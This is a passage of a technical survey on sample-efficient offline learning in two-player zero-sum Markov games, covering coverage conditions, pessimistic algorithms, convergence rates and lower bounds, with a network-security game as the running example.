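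exploitability of μ̂ ≤ 2 × expected sum of the bonuses when μ⋆ plays ν̂.

Covering the equilibrium is not enough because the log must also cover the pair (μ⋆, ν̂). The calculation produces the attacker ν̂, which tends to favor cells with low estimates, including cells with few records. Nobody can predict which cells it will favor, so the log has to cover μ⋆ against every attacker.

**Unilateral coverage limits that sum.** Only one player deviates from the equilibrium in (μ⋆, ν̂), so its occupancy d(s, a, b) is at most C⋆ times that of the behaviour policy. Each step has n/H episodes, so a situation that comes up often under (μ⋆, ν̂) must also have many records, and its bonus must be small. Up to constants and logarithms, each situation contributes at most √(d(s, a, b) × C⋆H³/n). There are SABH situations, and their occupancies add up to H, one for each step. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality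 says that a sum of square roots is largest when the terms are equal, which gives

√(SABH) × √(H × C⋆H³/n) = √(C⋆SABH⁵/n).

The Nash gap, which adds the attacker's exploitability, is of the same order.

### What the rate means

The gap shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, so halving it takes four times as much data. C⋆ reflects the log's coverage, and SAB is the number of cells at each step. H appears to the fifth power because errors accumulate over steps, later payoffs can be as large as H, and each step uses only 1/H of the log.

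The rate describes how the data requirement grows, but it is useless for estimating how much data to collect. Given the company's habits, Cui and Du's theorem, with its constants included, would require more than 100 billion episodes to guarantee that the defender in the security game is within 0.1 of the value. Once the log exists, the distance between the low and high values is a much better guide.

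A second version of the algorithm replaces H⁵ with H³, which cuts the data needed for a ten-step game by a factor of 100. It removes one of the two factors of H by wasting less of the log. The algorithm first computes rough values from a third of the episodes. It then uses another third, without splitting it by step, to estimate the value of what follows each action according to those rough values. It needs data split by step only to estimate the correction to the rough values, and the correction is small enough that a few records are enough.

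The other factor comes from a more precise bonus. Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the next state's value varies as widely as possible, while Bernstein's uses the variance seen in the log. A single step can have a variance of order H², which would give H³ over a whole episode, but the variances along an episode add up to at most H². This version needs at least about C⋆SABH⁴ episodes before its guarantee applies.

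With full coverage, the same algorithm has a Nash gap of order √(H³/(n·d_min)), where d_min is the smallest share of any cell in the log. This guarantee can be far better than the first. For example, if a log is spread evenly over a 10 by 10 table and the equilibrium is a single cell, C⋆ and AB are both 100. The first formula then multiplies the data requirement by 10,000, while the second multiplies it by 1/d_min, which is 100. The log and the algorithm are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the proof.

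The AB factor also disappears in turn-based games, where the second player sees the first player's move. These games always have an equilibrium without randomisation, so the policies in the proof use only one joint action in each state. The sum then has S terms per step instead of SAB, and the gap is of order √(C⋆SH³/n). Cui and Du left open whether the factor could be avoided when players move at the same time.

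### From AB to A + B

Yan and colleagues showed that it is. Their algorithm, VI-LCB-Game, needs a number of records proportional to A + B instead of AB. If each player has 100 actions, AB is 10,000 and A + B is 200, a 50-fold reduction. If the attacker has 100 actions and the defender has two, AB is 200 and A + B is 102, so the reduction is only about twofold.

A change to the second move of the proof shows why the number of terms can grow with A + B instead of AB. The change replaces ν̂ with an attacker who picks, in each state, the single action that is worst for μ⋆ in the low table. By definition, μ̂ does at least as well in that table against its own worst attacker as μ⋆ does against this one, and the rest of the argument stays the same. Because the new attacker uses only one action in each state, the sum has SA terms per step instead of SAB. The same argument for the other player gives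 SB terms, for a total of S(A + B).

VI-LCB-Game applies to games with no fixed end, in which a payoff t steps ahead counts for only γᵗ of its face value, with γ below 1. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) plays the role of H. The algorithm estimates one game from the whole log, without splitting it, and repeatedly updates the low and high estimates until they settle. Its bonus is of the Bernstein kind. Since the estimates now depend on records that the algorithm reuses, Yan and colleagues need a more delicate argument, called leave-one-out analysis, to show that the dependence does little harm. For an exploitability of at most ε for each player, the number of recorded steps must be of order

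C_clipped × S(A + B) / ((1 − γ)³ε²).

The clipped coefficient C_clipped is computed like C⋆, except that target occupancies are capped at 1/(S(A + B)). A situation that comes up very often under some deviation therefore does not need a proportionally large share of the log. C_clipped can be as small as 2AB/(S(A + B)). With 100 actions per player and 1,000 states, this minimum is 0.1, while C⋆ is at least 100.

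In the 10 by 10 table with an even log, occupancies are clipped at 1/20 and each cell has a share of 1/100, so C_clipped is 5. Multiplying by A + B gives 100, which equals 1/d_min in the rate for full coverage. If the log is spread evenly over only the 19 cells of the cross, the result is 19. The clipped formula therefore gives a smaller value when the log leaves out irrelevant cells, and it avoids the extra factor of AB that Cui and Du's first analysis would add.

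### Bonuses for whole policies

Cui and Du independently found another way to replace AB with A + B, in the paper that introduced strategy-wise bonuses. The original algorithm puts a margin around every cell and then averages the margins. But errors in different cells are independent and partly cancel when a player randomises, so the average needs a smaller margin than the original algorithm gives it.

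For example, suppose both players choose uniformly among ten actions, and the log has 100 records of each of the 100 joint actions. Ignoring constants, the margin for each joint action is 1/√100 = 0.1, so the average of the margins is also 0.1. But the average payoff is estimated from all 10,000 records, so its margin is 1/√10,000 = 0.01.

For policies μ and ν in state s, Cui and Du replace the first expression below with the second, again leaving out constants and logarithms:

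- cell by cell: H × sum over (a, b) of μ(a)ν(b) / √n(s, a, b)
- strategy-wise: H × √(K × sum over (a, b) of μ(a)²ν(b)² / n(s, a, b))

The learner chooses the policy after seeing the data, so the margin must hold for all policies at once, and the factor K accounts for this. K grows with the number of probabilities that describe a pair of policies, which is about A + B. In the example, √20 × 0.01 is roughly 0.045, still less than half of 0.1.

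The algorithm can no longer subtract the bonus cell by cell, since the bonus depends on both players' policies. Instead, in each state it searches for the defender policy with the highest worst-case value after the bonus is subtracted. This search is fast because the form of the bonus ensures that the attacker's worst reply is always a single action, so there are only B replies to check. The resulting Nash gap is of order √(C⋆S(A + B)H⁴/n).

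If the equilibrium is known to belong to a limited set of policies, K falls to roughly the logarithm of the set's size. For 1,000 candidates, K is about 7 plus a logarithmic term for the number of states and steps, compared with 200 for unrestricted policies when each player has 100 actions. If the set does not contain an equilibrium, the algorithm comes close to the best policy pair in it.

The advantage grows with the number of players. Five players with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions but only 50 individual ones. Adding a sixth player multiplies the joint actions by ten but adds only ten individual ones. For games with any number of players and partly shared interests, Cui and Du prove a gap bound that depends on the sum of the action counts, though with an extra factor of √S.

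In the worst case, the algorithm has to go through every possible combination of policies, which is unsurprising because such games are probably hard to solve even when the rules are known. The product can also reappear in the minimum log size. When C⋆ is defined from the behaviour policy, the theorem for many players requires a number of records inversely proportional to the smallest share of any cell that the behaviour policy visits. If five players choose uniformly among ten actions, that share is 1/100,000. A finer analysis removes this requirement for two-player zero-sum games.

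### Games described by features

Counting does not work when most states come up only once or not at all. For the linear games mentioned in the previous section, with D known features, Zhong and colleagues propose Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration. It follows the same steps as Cui and Du's algorithm, with linear regression in place of averages. Its bonus is

β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ),

where φ is the list of features of the situation, and Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over all records. If every cell has a separate feature of its own, the bonus is β/√(1 + n(s, a, b)), which is almost the same as before.

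The Nash gap is at most 4β times the relative uncertainty from the previous section, where β is of order DH. The gap is therefore at most of order D^(3/2)H²/√n under the linear version of unilateral coverage, and at most of order DH²/√n if the log is well explored, meaning that its features vary in every direction. These rates are poor for small tabular games, where D would be SAB.

Xiong, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, trace an unnecessary factor of √D to the reuse of the same records at every step. The standard proof handles this reuse by bounding the error for every value function the regression might produce. They instead split the next state's value into the true equilibrium value, which does not depend on the data, and a small remainder. This resembles the rough values and corrections in Cui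 and Du's second algorithm. Giving less weight to high-variance records then improves the dependence on H. Both improvements require a well-explored log, a stronger condition than unilateral coverage.

### Which rates are the best possible

A rate is optimal if no method can do substantially better in the worst case. A game in which one player has only one action is an ordinary decision problem, so every lower bound for a single decision-maker also applies to games. Cui and Du use this to show that their rates for full coverage and for turn-based games are optimal, and that √(C⋆SABH³/n) has the optimal dependence on C⋆, S and H.

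Such an argument cannot show how the rate must depend on the number of actions each player has. Yan and colleagues therefore built a family of games that differ in max(A, B) hidden yes-or-no settings. If the log is too small, too many settings remain uncertain, and the learner's policies are exploitable in at least one of the games. The resulting lower bound on the log's size matches the amount of data VI-LCB-Game needs, up to logarithmic factors.

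| Method | Type of game | Coverage | Order of the Nash gap | Optimal up to logarithms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic Nash Value Iteration, simple bonus (Cui and Du) | Tabular | Unilateral | √(C⋆SABH⁵/n) | No |
| The same, variance-based bonus | Tabular | Unilateral | √(C⋆SABH³/n) | Only in C⋆, S and H |
| The same, variance-based bonus | Tabular | Full | √(H³/(n·d_min)) | Yes |
| The same, variance-based bonus | Turn-based | Unilateral | √(C⋆SH³/n) | Yes |
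| Strategy-wise bonus (Cui and Du) | Tabular | Unilateral | √(C⋆S(A + B)H⁴/n) | No, √H too large |
| VI-LCB-Game (Yan and colleagues) | Tabular, no fixed end | Unilateral, clipped | √(C_clipped·S(A + B)/((1 − γ)³N)) | Yes |
| Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration (Zhong and colleagues) | Linear | Unilateral | D^(3/2)H²/√n | Only up to factors of D and H |
| The same | Linear | Well explored | DH²/√n | No |
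| Variance-weighted regression (Xiong and colleagues) | Linear | Well explored | Smaller than the row above by √D, with a better dependence on H | Yes, for large logs |

In the table, n counts whole episodes and N counts single steps.

Work from 2026 has mostly studied different problems instead of improving these rates. *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* applies the method to one-step games with private information, such as auctions. The learner sees both players' private information in the log, but the policy it produces may use only the defender's. Exploitability still falls as 1/√n. Hiding information can change how much data the learner needs, because it changes the equilibrium. In one family of games with K possible private facts per player, the coverage coefficient is 4K with hidden information and 4K² without (40 and 400 for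 K = 10). With other logs, the coefficient can be larger when information is hidden.

Faster rates are possible in games that penalise players for departing from a reference policy. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) obtains a gap of order 1/n in these games under unilateral coverage, and *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) obtains the same order when the games have several steps. Neither method subtracts a bonus.

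## What data a defender needs when only its own policy matters

Unilateral coverage lets a learner find good policies for both players. A company protecting its network doesn't need a good attacker policy, so it cares only about the defender's exploitability. The proof for pessimistic learning shows that this easier goal requires only half of unilateral coverage, namely data that covers the defender's equilibrium policy against every attacker policy.

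### The defender's rows

The bound on the exploitability of the learned defender μ̂ depends only on the bonuses that come up when the equilibrium defender μ⋆ plays ν̂, the attacker from the low tables. Only the attacker departs from the equilibrium in this pair. Deviations by the defender matter only for the learned attacker's bound. A defender can therefore make do with a weaker condition:

- One-sided coverage: for one policy μ⋆ that guarantees the value of the game, the log covers (μ⋆, ν) for every attacker policy ν.

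The matching coefficient, C_def, is the largest ratio of d(s, a, b) under (μ⋆, ν) to d(s, a, b) under the behaviour policy. If several policies guarantee the value, C_def is the smallest of their coefficients. C_def can replace C⋆ in Cui and Du's bound for the defender, and it is never larger than C⋆.

In a one-step game, one-sided coverage requires only the rows that the robust policy uses. For a 10 by 10 table, this gives:

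| Actions each player mixes at equilibrium | Cells in the defender's rows | Cells in the full cross |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 19 |
| 2 | 20 | 36 |
| 5 | 50 | 75 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |

The saving depends on which player has more options. Suppose the equilibrium is a single cell, the defender has 100 configurations and the attacker has five attacks. The cross has 104 cells, but the defender's row has only five. If the defender instead has five configurations and the attacker has 100 attacks, the row has 100 of the 104 cells, so dropping the column saves only four.

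The data requirement is no smaller in the first shift of the security game either. The robust defender watches both entrances some of the time, so its rows cover the whole table. With the company's log, C_def is 33.3, the same as C⋆, because the worst cell (a watched VPN under attack) lies in the defender's half. The amount of data needed still grows rapidly with the length of the game. In the example with ten actions per player and a new state for every joint action, the first three steps require 10, 100 and 1,000 situations instead of 19, 199 and 1,999.

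The argument also works with any other defender policy μ in place of μ⋆:

guaranteed payoff of μ̂ ≥ guaranteed payoff of μ − 2 × expected sum of the bonuses when μ plays ν̂.

Rashidinejad and colleagues proved the corresponding result for a single decision-maker. In a game, the log has to cover every attack on the comparison policy. If the log covers every attack on a decent defender policy but misses some attacks on the best one, the learner gets roughly the decent policy's guarantee.

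### One-sided conditions in related problems

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, prove a theorem of this one-sided kind. In their game, two language models answer the same prompt and a judge picks the better answer. The learner wants one model that no rival can beat, with a penalty for moving far from the initial model. It considers every preference function that fits the logged comparisons, and chooses the policy with the best worst case over those functions and all rivals. The exploitability is at most

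4β√(C/n), with β² = 2 ln(M/δ),

where M is the number of candidate preference functions, n the number of comparisons and δ the accepted probability of failure. C measures how much larger the errors in predicted preferences can be when the equilibrium policy meets some rival than they are on the log. With 1,000 candidates, δ = 5% and C = 10, about 320,000 comparisons guarantee an exploitability of 0.1.

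A C as low as 10 is unrealistic for language models, because long answers make any two models' outputs very different. Ye and colleagues cite a training run in which the trained model's answers were, on average, more than e²⁵ (about 70 billion) times as likely under that model as under the initial one. They conclude that the coefficient "probably explodes" in practice.

The game is symmetric, since either model can take either role. A record of answer a against answer b is also a record of b against a, so data covering the defender's row also covers the attacker's column. One-sided and unilateral coverage are therefore equivalent. If both players use the learned policy, the Nash gap is at most twice that policy's exploitability.

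Robust reinforcement learning also has a one-sided coverage condition. The opponent is the environment, whose transition probabilities may change within set limits. For example, an engineer may train a robot in a simulator and want it to work in any real environment close to the simulated one. Blanchet, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, take the worst case twice, first over the models that fit the data and then over the permitted changes to each model. The data need to cover only the optimal robust policy, in both the original environment and the changed ones. To find an equilibrium in a game with several players, they need a robust version of unilateral coverage.

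The log must include the robust policy's actions in the states to which the environment's moves can lead. It does not have to include the moves themselves, because the learner knows the limits on them and can calculate their effects from ordinary transitions. If the permitted changes shrink to zero, the coefficient in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (2022) becomes the ordinary single-decision-maker coefficient for covering one good policy.

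### What the attacker's half is for

The attacker's half of the cross still has a use, even for someone who wants only a defender. Cui and Du's two games with the unlogged cell show what it is:

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| a₂ | 0 or 1 (not in the log) | 0.75 |

In the low game, where the missing payoff is 0, the robust policy is a₁. The log contains that entire row, so one-sided coverage holds, and the pessimistic learner correctly picks a₁. But the log is not enough to confirm that a₁ is robust, because the high game could just as well have produced the same log.

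The defender's row shows how much a policy guarantees, and the attacker's column shows that no other policy can guarantee more. A learner with only the row may find the best policy but cannot prove that it is the best. The high tables are therefore worth computing even if the attacker they produce is not needed, because the difference between the high and low values is also an upper bound on the defender's exploitability alone. Here that bound is 0.5, although the defender's exploitability in the low game is 0.

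In the high game, the robust policy is a₂ and the missing cell is in its row, so one-sided coverage fails. Missing this one cell is enough to rule out a general guarantee. Let p be the probability that the learned defender plays a₁. Its exploitability is 0.25(1 − p) in the low game and at least 0.25p in the high game. These sum to at least 0.25, so every learner's exploitability is at least 0.125 in one of the two games, however long the log is.

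### Forgone value and unforeseen exploitation

Missing data can harm a defender in two ways. It may turn down a good policy because the log does not show that the policy is safe, or it may adopt a policy that an attacker can exploit in ways the learner did not expect. Suppose the learner attaches a promised floor to its policy, meaning the payoff it expects against the worst attacker. The real floor is what the policy actually earns against that attacker. Then

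exploitability = (value of the game − promised floor) + (promised floor − real floor).

The first bracket is forgone value, and the second is unforeseen exploitation.

A learner that fills the missing cell with 0.5, the average of the three logged payoffs, rates row a₂ above row a₁ against both attacks. It therefore picks a₂ and estimates a payoff of at least 0.5. A pessimistic learner fills the cell with 0, picks a₁ and estimates a payoff of at least 0.25.

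| Learner | Game | Promised floor | Real floor | Value of the game | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, picks a₂ | Low | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Averaging, picks a₂ | High | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Pessimistic, picks a₁ | Low | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Pessimistic, picks a₁ | High | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

In the low game, the averaging learner estimates that its policy guarantees 0.5, but it gets 0. Its exploitability is only 0.25, because no defender can guarantee more than 0.25 in that game. The pessimistic learner always gets at least what it estimates, but in the high game it gets 0.5 less than it could. The averaging learner therefore has the lower maximum exploitability, 0.25 against 0.5, even though its estimate was wrong. Exploitability alone doesn't show whether a defender was misled or just cautious, which matters to anyone who relied on the estimate.

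Pessimism prevents unforeseen exploitation whatever the log covers. To show that the pessimistic value estimate is no higher than the learned policy's true worst-case value, the proof assumes only that every estimate is within its margin of error. It uses coverage later, to limit how much value the learner forgoes.

With poor coverage, the floor can be correct but useless. Suppose that, in a single-shift example, no attacker in the company's log ever tried the VPN. Both cells for VPN attacks get a low estimate of 0, so every defender policy has a floor of 0, the lowest possible payoff, although the true value is 2/3. Because all policies tie, the algorithm may return one that always watches mail, which an attacker can defeat every time by choosing the VPN. The company could break the tie in favour of policies that do well against the logged attacks, but the guarantee would still be 0.

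If the company has an option with a known payoff, such as disconnecting the network for a shift and scoring 0.3 whatever the attacker does, the pessimistic learner will choose it every time. This guarantees a useful minimum score, but one about 0.37 below the best policy's. Refusing to answer can be a similar default for a language model.

The floor is also guaranteed only if the table has a column for every attack. A listed attack with no records lowers the floor, but an attack missing from the table does not, so the defender may do worse than the floor.

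### Guaranteed payoff or smallest exploitability

If the rules of a game are known, the policy with the highest guaranteed payoff also has zero exploitability. When the log has gaps, the two standards can favour different policies. The table below compares four policies for the game with the missing cell. In the last column, the missing payoff can be any number from 0 to 1.

| Defender policy | Guaranteed payoff | Largest exploitability, payoff 0 or 1 | Largest exploitability, any payoff from 0 to 1 |
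|---|---|---|---|
| Always a₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always a₂ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| a₁ and a₂ equally often | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| a₂ two times in three | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

Always playing a₁ has the best guarantee and the worst exploitability. Choosing between a₁ and a₂ with a fair coin halves the guarantee, but falls short of the value by only 0.125 in either game. If the missing payoff can be anything from 0 to 1, the coin falls furthest short when that payoff is 0.75, and playing a₂ with probability 2/3 is better.

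Economists have studied the same conflict in decisions about new policies, where they call the two standards maximin welfare and minimax regret. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) considers a government that has trial results from other countries and must decide whether to adopt a policy at home. Even perfectly accurate results from abroad may not settle whether the policy would help.

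Under maximin, the government keeps the status quo regardless of the data. The theorem assumes that the status quo can have its worst outcome in a situation where keeping it is still the right choice. Adopting the policy there can only make matters worse, so no rule has a better worst case than keeping the status quo. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) repeats an earlier criticism that maximin is "unreasonably pessimistic" and recommends minimax regret when it is difficult to say in advance how likely each possibility is.

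The criticism applies less directly to pessimistic learning in games. The government considers the worst case over all possible worlds, before any data arrive. The pessimistic learner considers only games consistent with the log, within the margins of error, so good records can raise its guarantee. In the example, the records of row a₁ raise it from 0 to 0.25.

Minimax regret usually leads to randomisation when the data leave enough room for doubt. If the data reveal only the range of possible effects, and that range includes both gains and losses, the best probability of adopting the new policy is

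largest possible gain / (largest possible gain + largest possible loss).

In the game, switching from a₁ to a₂ can raise the guaranteed payoff by up to 0.5 or lower it by up to 0.25. The formula gives 0.5/0.75 = 2/3, which is the last policy in the table. Unlike mixing in rock-paper-scissors, this mixing protects the defender against not knowing the missing payoff, and would be pointless if the defender knew it.

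Montiel Olea and colleagues also find that infinitely many rules can share the smallest worst-case regret while recommending different actions for the same data. Eliminating dominated rules cannot narrow the choice, because every rule in their setting is admissible, meaning that no other rule does at least as well in every possible world and better in some. The first three policies in the table illustrate this, since each does worse than another in one game and better in the other.

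The guaranteed payoff is the better standard when a low result would be a disaster, or when deciding whether a system is safe enough to deploy. The learner can also calculate a lower bound on it from the log. Exploitability is more useful for comparing learning methods, and when too much caution would do real harm. A learner's exploitability is not higher just because every defender does badly in the game. But zero exploitability does not mean a defender is safe, since even the best defender in the low game gets only 0.25.

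Worst-case exploitability does not favor pessimism in particular either. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, a 2021 paper on learning from fixed datasets, proves that for choices among a fixed set of options, any method that ranks the options by a suitably adjusted score is close to optimal by the ordinary minimax standard. The paper has to weight the worst case differently to justify pessimism over those other methods.

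A designer who can assign probabilities to the possible games may prefer the best average result. *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (2023) shows that choosing the option with the highest lower bound is generally not the best way to get it. If the low and high games are equally likely, always playing a₁ guarantees 0.25 on average and always playing a₂ guarantees 0.375. Always playing a₁ has the best average only if the low game has probability at least 3/4. Between 1/2 and 3/4, the fair coin is best.

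A learner can keep forgoing value even if it is later allowed to collect more data. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) gives an example in which the best option has the fewest records and all other options have fixed payoffs. If a pessimistic learner does not choose the best option in the first round, it never will, because each further round shrinks the penalty on the option it does choose and adds no records for the best one. Similarly, a defender who always plays a₁ will never find out what a₂ earns against b₁, and in the high game it forgoes 0.5 every round.

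### When players have private information

*Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* also focuses on the defender alone in its theory of one-step games with private information. The theory measures success by the defender's exploitability against attackers who know the learned policy but see only public information and their own private information.

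Besides subtracting bonuses, the algorithm estimates the probability of each combination of private facts. It then uses linear programming to find the defender policy with the best guaranteed payoff under these estimates. It needs no high table and returns no attacker policy. Estimating the probabilities weakens the guarantee. With ten possible facts per player, the bound on exploitability is about nine times what it would be if the probabilities were known.

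The theorem formally assumes unilateral coverage, including deviations by the defender. But the proof uses the coefficient only for the equilibrium defender against the attacker who does best under the low estimates, so one-sided coverage would be enough. The theorem also requires a minimum log size inversely proportional to the share of the rarest combination anywhere in the log. The proof needs reliable counts only in the defender's half, so this requirement could be relaxed too.

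The paper uses a guessing game to show how hidden information changes the data requirement. Each player draws a private number from 1 to K and chooses an action from 0 to K. Action 0 always earns one point. Any other action is a guess at the opponent's number and earns two points if right and nothing if wrong. The payoff is half the difference between the defender's points and the attacker's.

If the numbers are hidden, a guess earns 2/K points on average. This is less than one when K is at least 3, so both players choose the safe action. If the numbers are visible, both players name the right number. In either version, the coefficient for a log of independent players is

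1 / (share of the defender's rarest equilibrium action × share of the attacker's rarest action).

The shares are those in the log. For K = 10, two different logs give opposite results:

| Share of the safe action in the log | Share of each guess | Coefficient, numbers hidden | Coefficient, numbers visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 40 | 400 |
| 1% | 9.9% | 10,201 | 1,020 |

In the first log, players mostly chose the safe action, which is the equilibrium action when the numbers are hidden. Hiding the numbers therefore reduces the coefficient by a factor of K. In the second log, players mostly guessed, and hiding the numbers increases the coefficient by the same factor. The game is symmetric, so C_def has the same values as the two-sided coefficients in the table.

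If the defender's policy is held fixed, the coefficient is the same whether or not the attacker knows the defender's private fact. The coefficient depends only on the single worst ratio, and an attacker can already produce that ratio by always taking the relevant action when it sees the corresponding private fact of its own.

The result changes if the coefficient is the sum of the ratios for all situations. A better-informed attacker can then choose a different rare action for each of the defender's private facts. This can multiply the coefficient by up to the number of those facts or the number of attacker actions, whichever is smaller. This increase does not occur if the logged players chose their actions independently, each using only public information and their own private facts.

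## When thinner data is enough

The coefficients C⋆ and C_def depend on the deviation with the worst coverage in the log, so a deviation with few records raises the data requirement even when those records already show it is a mistake. Both coefficients also treat every situation as separate, so records of one attack don't count towards coverage of a similar one. A learner can reduce the data requirement by dismissing bad deviations early and by using a model to generalise from recorded situations to others. Early dismissal needs no new assumptions in a small tabular problem, but generalising relies on a model that may be impossible to test with the logged data.

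### Dismissing bad deviations early

Zhang and colleagues call their algorithm Bellman-Consistent Equilibrium Learning, or BCEL. It judges whole policies instead of adding a bonus to each cell. It starts with a set of policies and a set F of value functions, each of which predicts the total payoff that will follow from any state and joint action. BCEL can handle any number of players, but in a zero-sum game it works like this:

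1. For every pair of policies, including pairs in which one player deviates, keep all the value functions in F that are consistent with the log. A function is consistent if its prediction for a situation roughly matches the recorded payoff plus its own prediction for what comes next.
2. Find the highest and lowest values that the remaining functions give the pair at the start of the game.
3. For each candidate pair, estimate what each player could gain by deviating. This is the highest plausible value of the player's best deviation minus the lowest plausible value of the candidate, with both values seen from that player's side. The larger of the two players' results is the candidate's estimated gap.
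4. Return the candidate with the smallest estimated gap.

Step 1 has to allow for chance. Even the correct function will miss individual records, because the next state is random. BCEL therefore subtracts the smallest error that any function in F achieves on the same prediction task:

error of f = average of (f(s, a, b) − r − γf(s′))² − min over g in F of the average of (g(s, a, b) − r − γf(s′))².

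Here f(s′) is f's prediction for the next state when both players follow the policies under evaluation. The algorithm keeps f if this error is below a threshold that shrinks like 1/n. As long as the true value functions pass this test, the estimated gap is at least as large as the true gap, so a fragile pair of policies cannot have a small estimated gap.

In a zero-sum game, the learner can also add the two players' results instead of taking the larger one. It can then choose each player's policy separately, as in Pessimistic Nash Value Iteration, using the low values for the defender and the high values for the attacker. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for this version.

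### What each term of the bound means

If F contains the right functions, then with high probability BCEL's output satisfies

gap of the output ≤ gap of π + Δ(π) + Δ(π̃) + shortfall of π̃.

The pair π can be any pair in the set. For each player, π̃ is the deviation from π by that player that minimizes the sum. The larger of the two players' sums is the one that counts. The learner does not need to know π or π̃.

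- The gap of π is zero if π is an equilibrium.
- Δ(π) is the distance between the highest and lowest plausible values of π. It is small if the log covers π well.
- Δ(π̃) is the same distance for the deviation.
- The shortfall is the amount by which the highest plausible value of π̃ falls below that of the most promising deviation, which is the one with the highest plausible value of all. Zhang and colleagues call this deviation the optimistic best response.

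If π̃ is the most promising deviation, its shortfall is zero, and good coverage of the equilibrium and π̃ is enough. The other deviations may have very wide ranges, but the top of each range is lower than the top of π̃'s, so step 3 never uses them.

The bound can be small even if the most promising deviation has few records. Suppose these are the defender's options against the equilibrium attacker:

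| Defender's policy | Lowest plausible value | Highest plausible value | Δ | Shortfall | Δ + shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Deviation A | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Deviation B | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.51 |

Keeping the same policy counts as a deviation, so π̃ can be the equilibrium itself. This choice contributes 0.07 to the bound, whereas A, the most promising deviation, would contribute 0.46. Adding Δ(π) = 0.02 to the 0.07 gives a bound of 0.09. More records of A could lower this bound, but more records of B could not, because B's highest plausible value is already below the equilibrium's.

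The last column is always the highest plausible value of any deviation minus the lowest plausible value of π̃. The log therefore needs only enough records of a bad deviation to bring its highest plausible value down to about the equilibrium payoff. If there are no records, that value stays at the maximum the game allows, unless the functions in F rule that out. In Cui and Du's two games with a shared log, the missing payoff could be 1, so switching to a₂ remains the most promising deviation from (a₁, b₁), and the bound stays large. BCEL is thus compatible with their proof that unilateral coverage is necessary in the worst case.

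### An example with rare deviations

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the saving with this game, in which the defender chooses the row:

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| a₂ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| a₃ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The equilibrium is (a₁, b₁). The defender would lose 0.25 by leaving a₁, and the attacker would concede another 0.25 by leaving b₁. (The paper's text has the roles reversed. If the column player were maximising, that player would switch to b₂ and (a₁, b₁) would not be an equilibrium.)

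Suppose the equilibrium cell makes up a share p₁ = 0.5 of the log and each of the other four cells in the cross makes up p₂ = 0.001. The four corners share the rest, at 0.124 each. For an accuracy of ε = 0.01, leaving out constants and logarithms, the two bounds require:

- unilateral bound: 1/(p₂ε²) = 10,000,000 samples
- adaptive bound: the larger of 1/p₂ = 1,000 and 1/(p₁ε²) = 20,000, so 20,000 samples

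With 20,000 samples, each rare cell has about 20 records. If the payoffs are wins and losses, an average of 20 records has a typical error of about 0.1. That error is far too large for estimating a payoff to within 0.01, but it is usually small enough to show that a deviation lowers the payoff by 0.25. The remaining samples go towards measuring the equilibrium cell, which has 10,000 records.

The saving depends on deviations being clearly worse for the player who makes them. Ruling out a deviation that lowers that player's payoff by g takes around 1/g² records. That is 16 records when g is 0.25, but 2,500 when g is 0.02, which would mean 2.5 million samples in this log. In a mixed equilibrium, some deviations don't lower the player's payoff at all, so no amount of data can rule them out. The company in the security game therefore gains little from BCEL, because an attacker who always targets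 the VPN does as well against the equilibrium defender as one who randomises.

BCEL needs a lot of computation because it has to go through every policy in the set, and Zhang and colleagues leave an efficient version to future work. Jiang and Xie report that an efficient method for single decision-makers runs into difficulties in zero-sum games. BCEL's guarantee also holds only against attackers in the chosen set of policies. If an attacker outside the set can do better, the bound grows by the difference.

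### Covering situations that are not in the log

A model can extend coverage to situations without any records. Zhang and colleagues measure coverage by how much prediction errors can grow when play moves away from the log:

C_F(π) is the largest ratio, over all f in F, of f's mean squared error under π to its mean squared error on the log.

In a one-step game, the error of f is the predicted payoff minus the true one. In longer games, it is the mismatch between f's prediction for one step and what follows. C_F is never larger than the ordinary ratio of occupancies, and it can be finite when that ratio is infinite. *Beyond Pessimism* uses a similar measure, the D²-divergence, for individual situations.

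Suppose a company can set a content filter's strictness a anywhere from 0 (lenient) to 1 (strict), and an attacker can disguise a request to a degree b, from 0 (open) to 1 (fully disguised). The learner assumes that the defender's payoff has the form

payoff = θ₀ + θ₁a + θ₂b + θ₃ab.

This model has four unknowns, so four suitable cells determine all the others. In the table below, the log covers only the four corner cells, each equally often, and the model predicts the rest.

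| | Open | Half disguised | Fully disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Medium | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Strict | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

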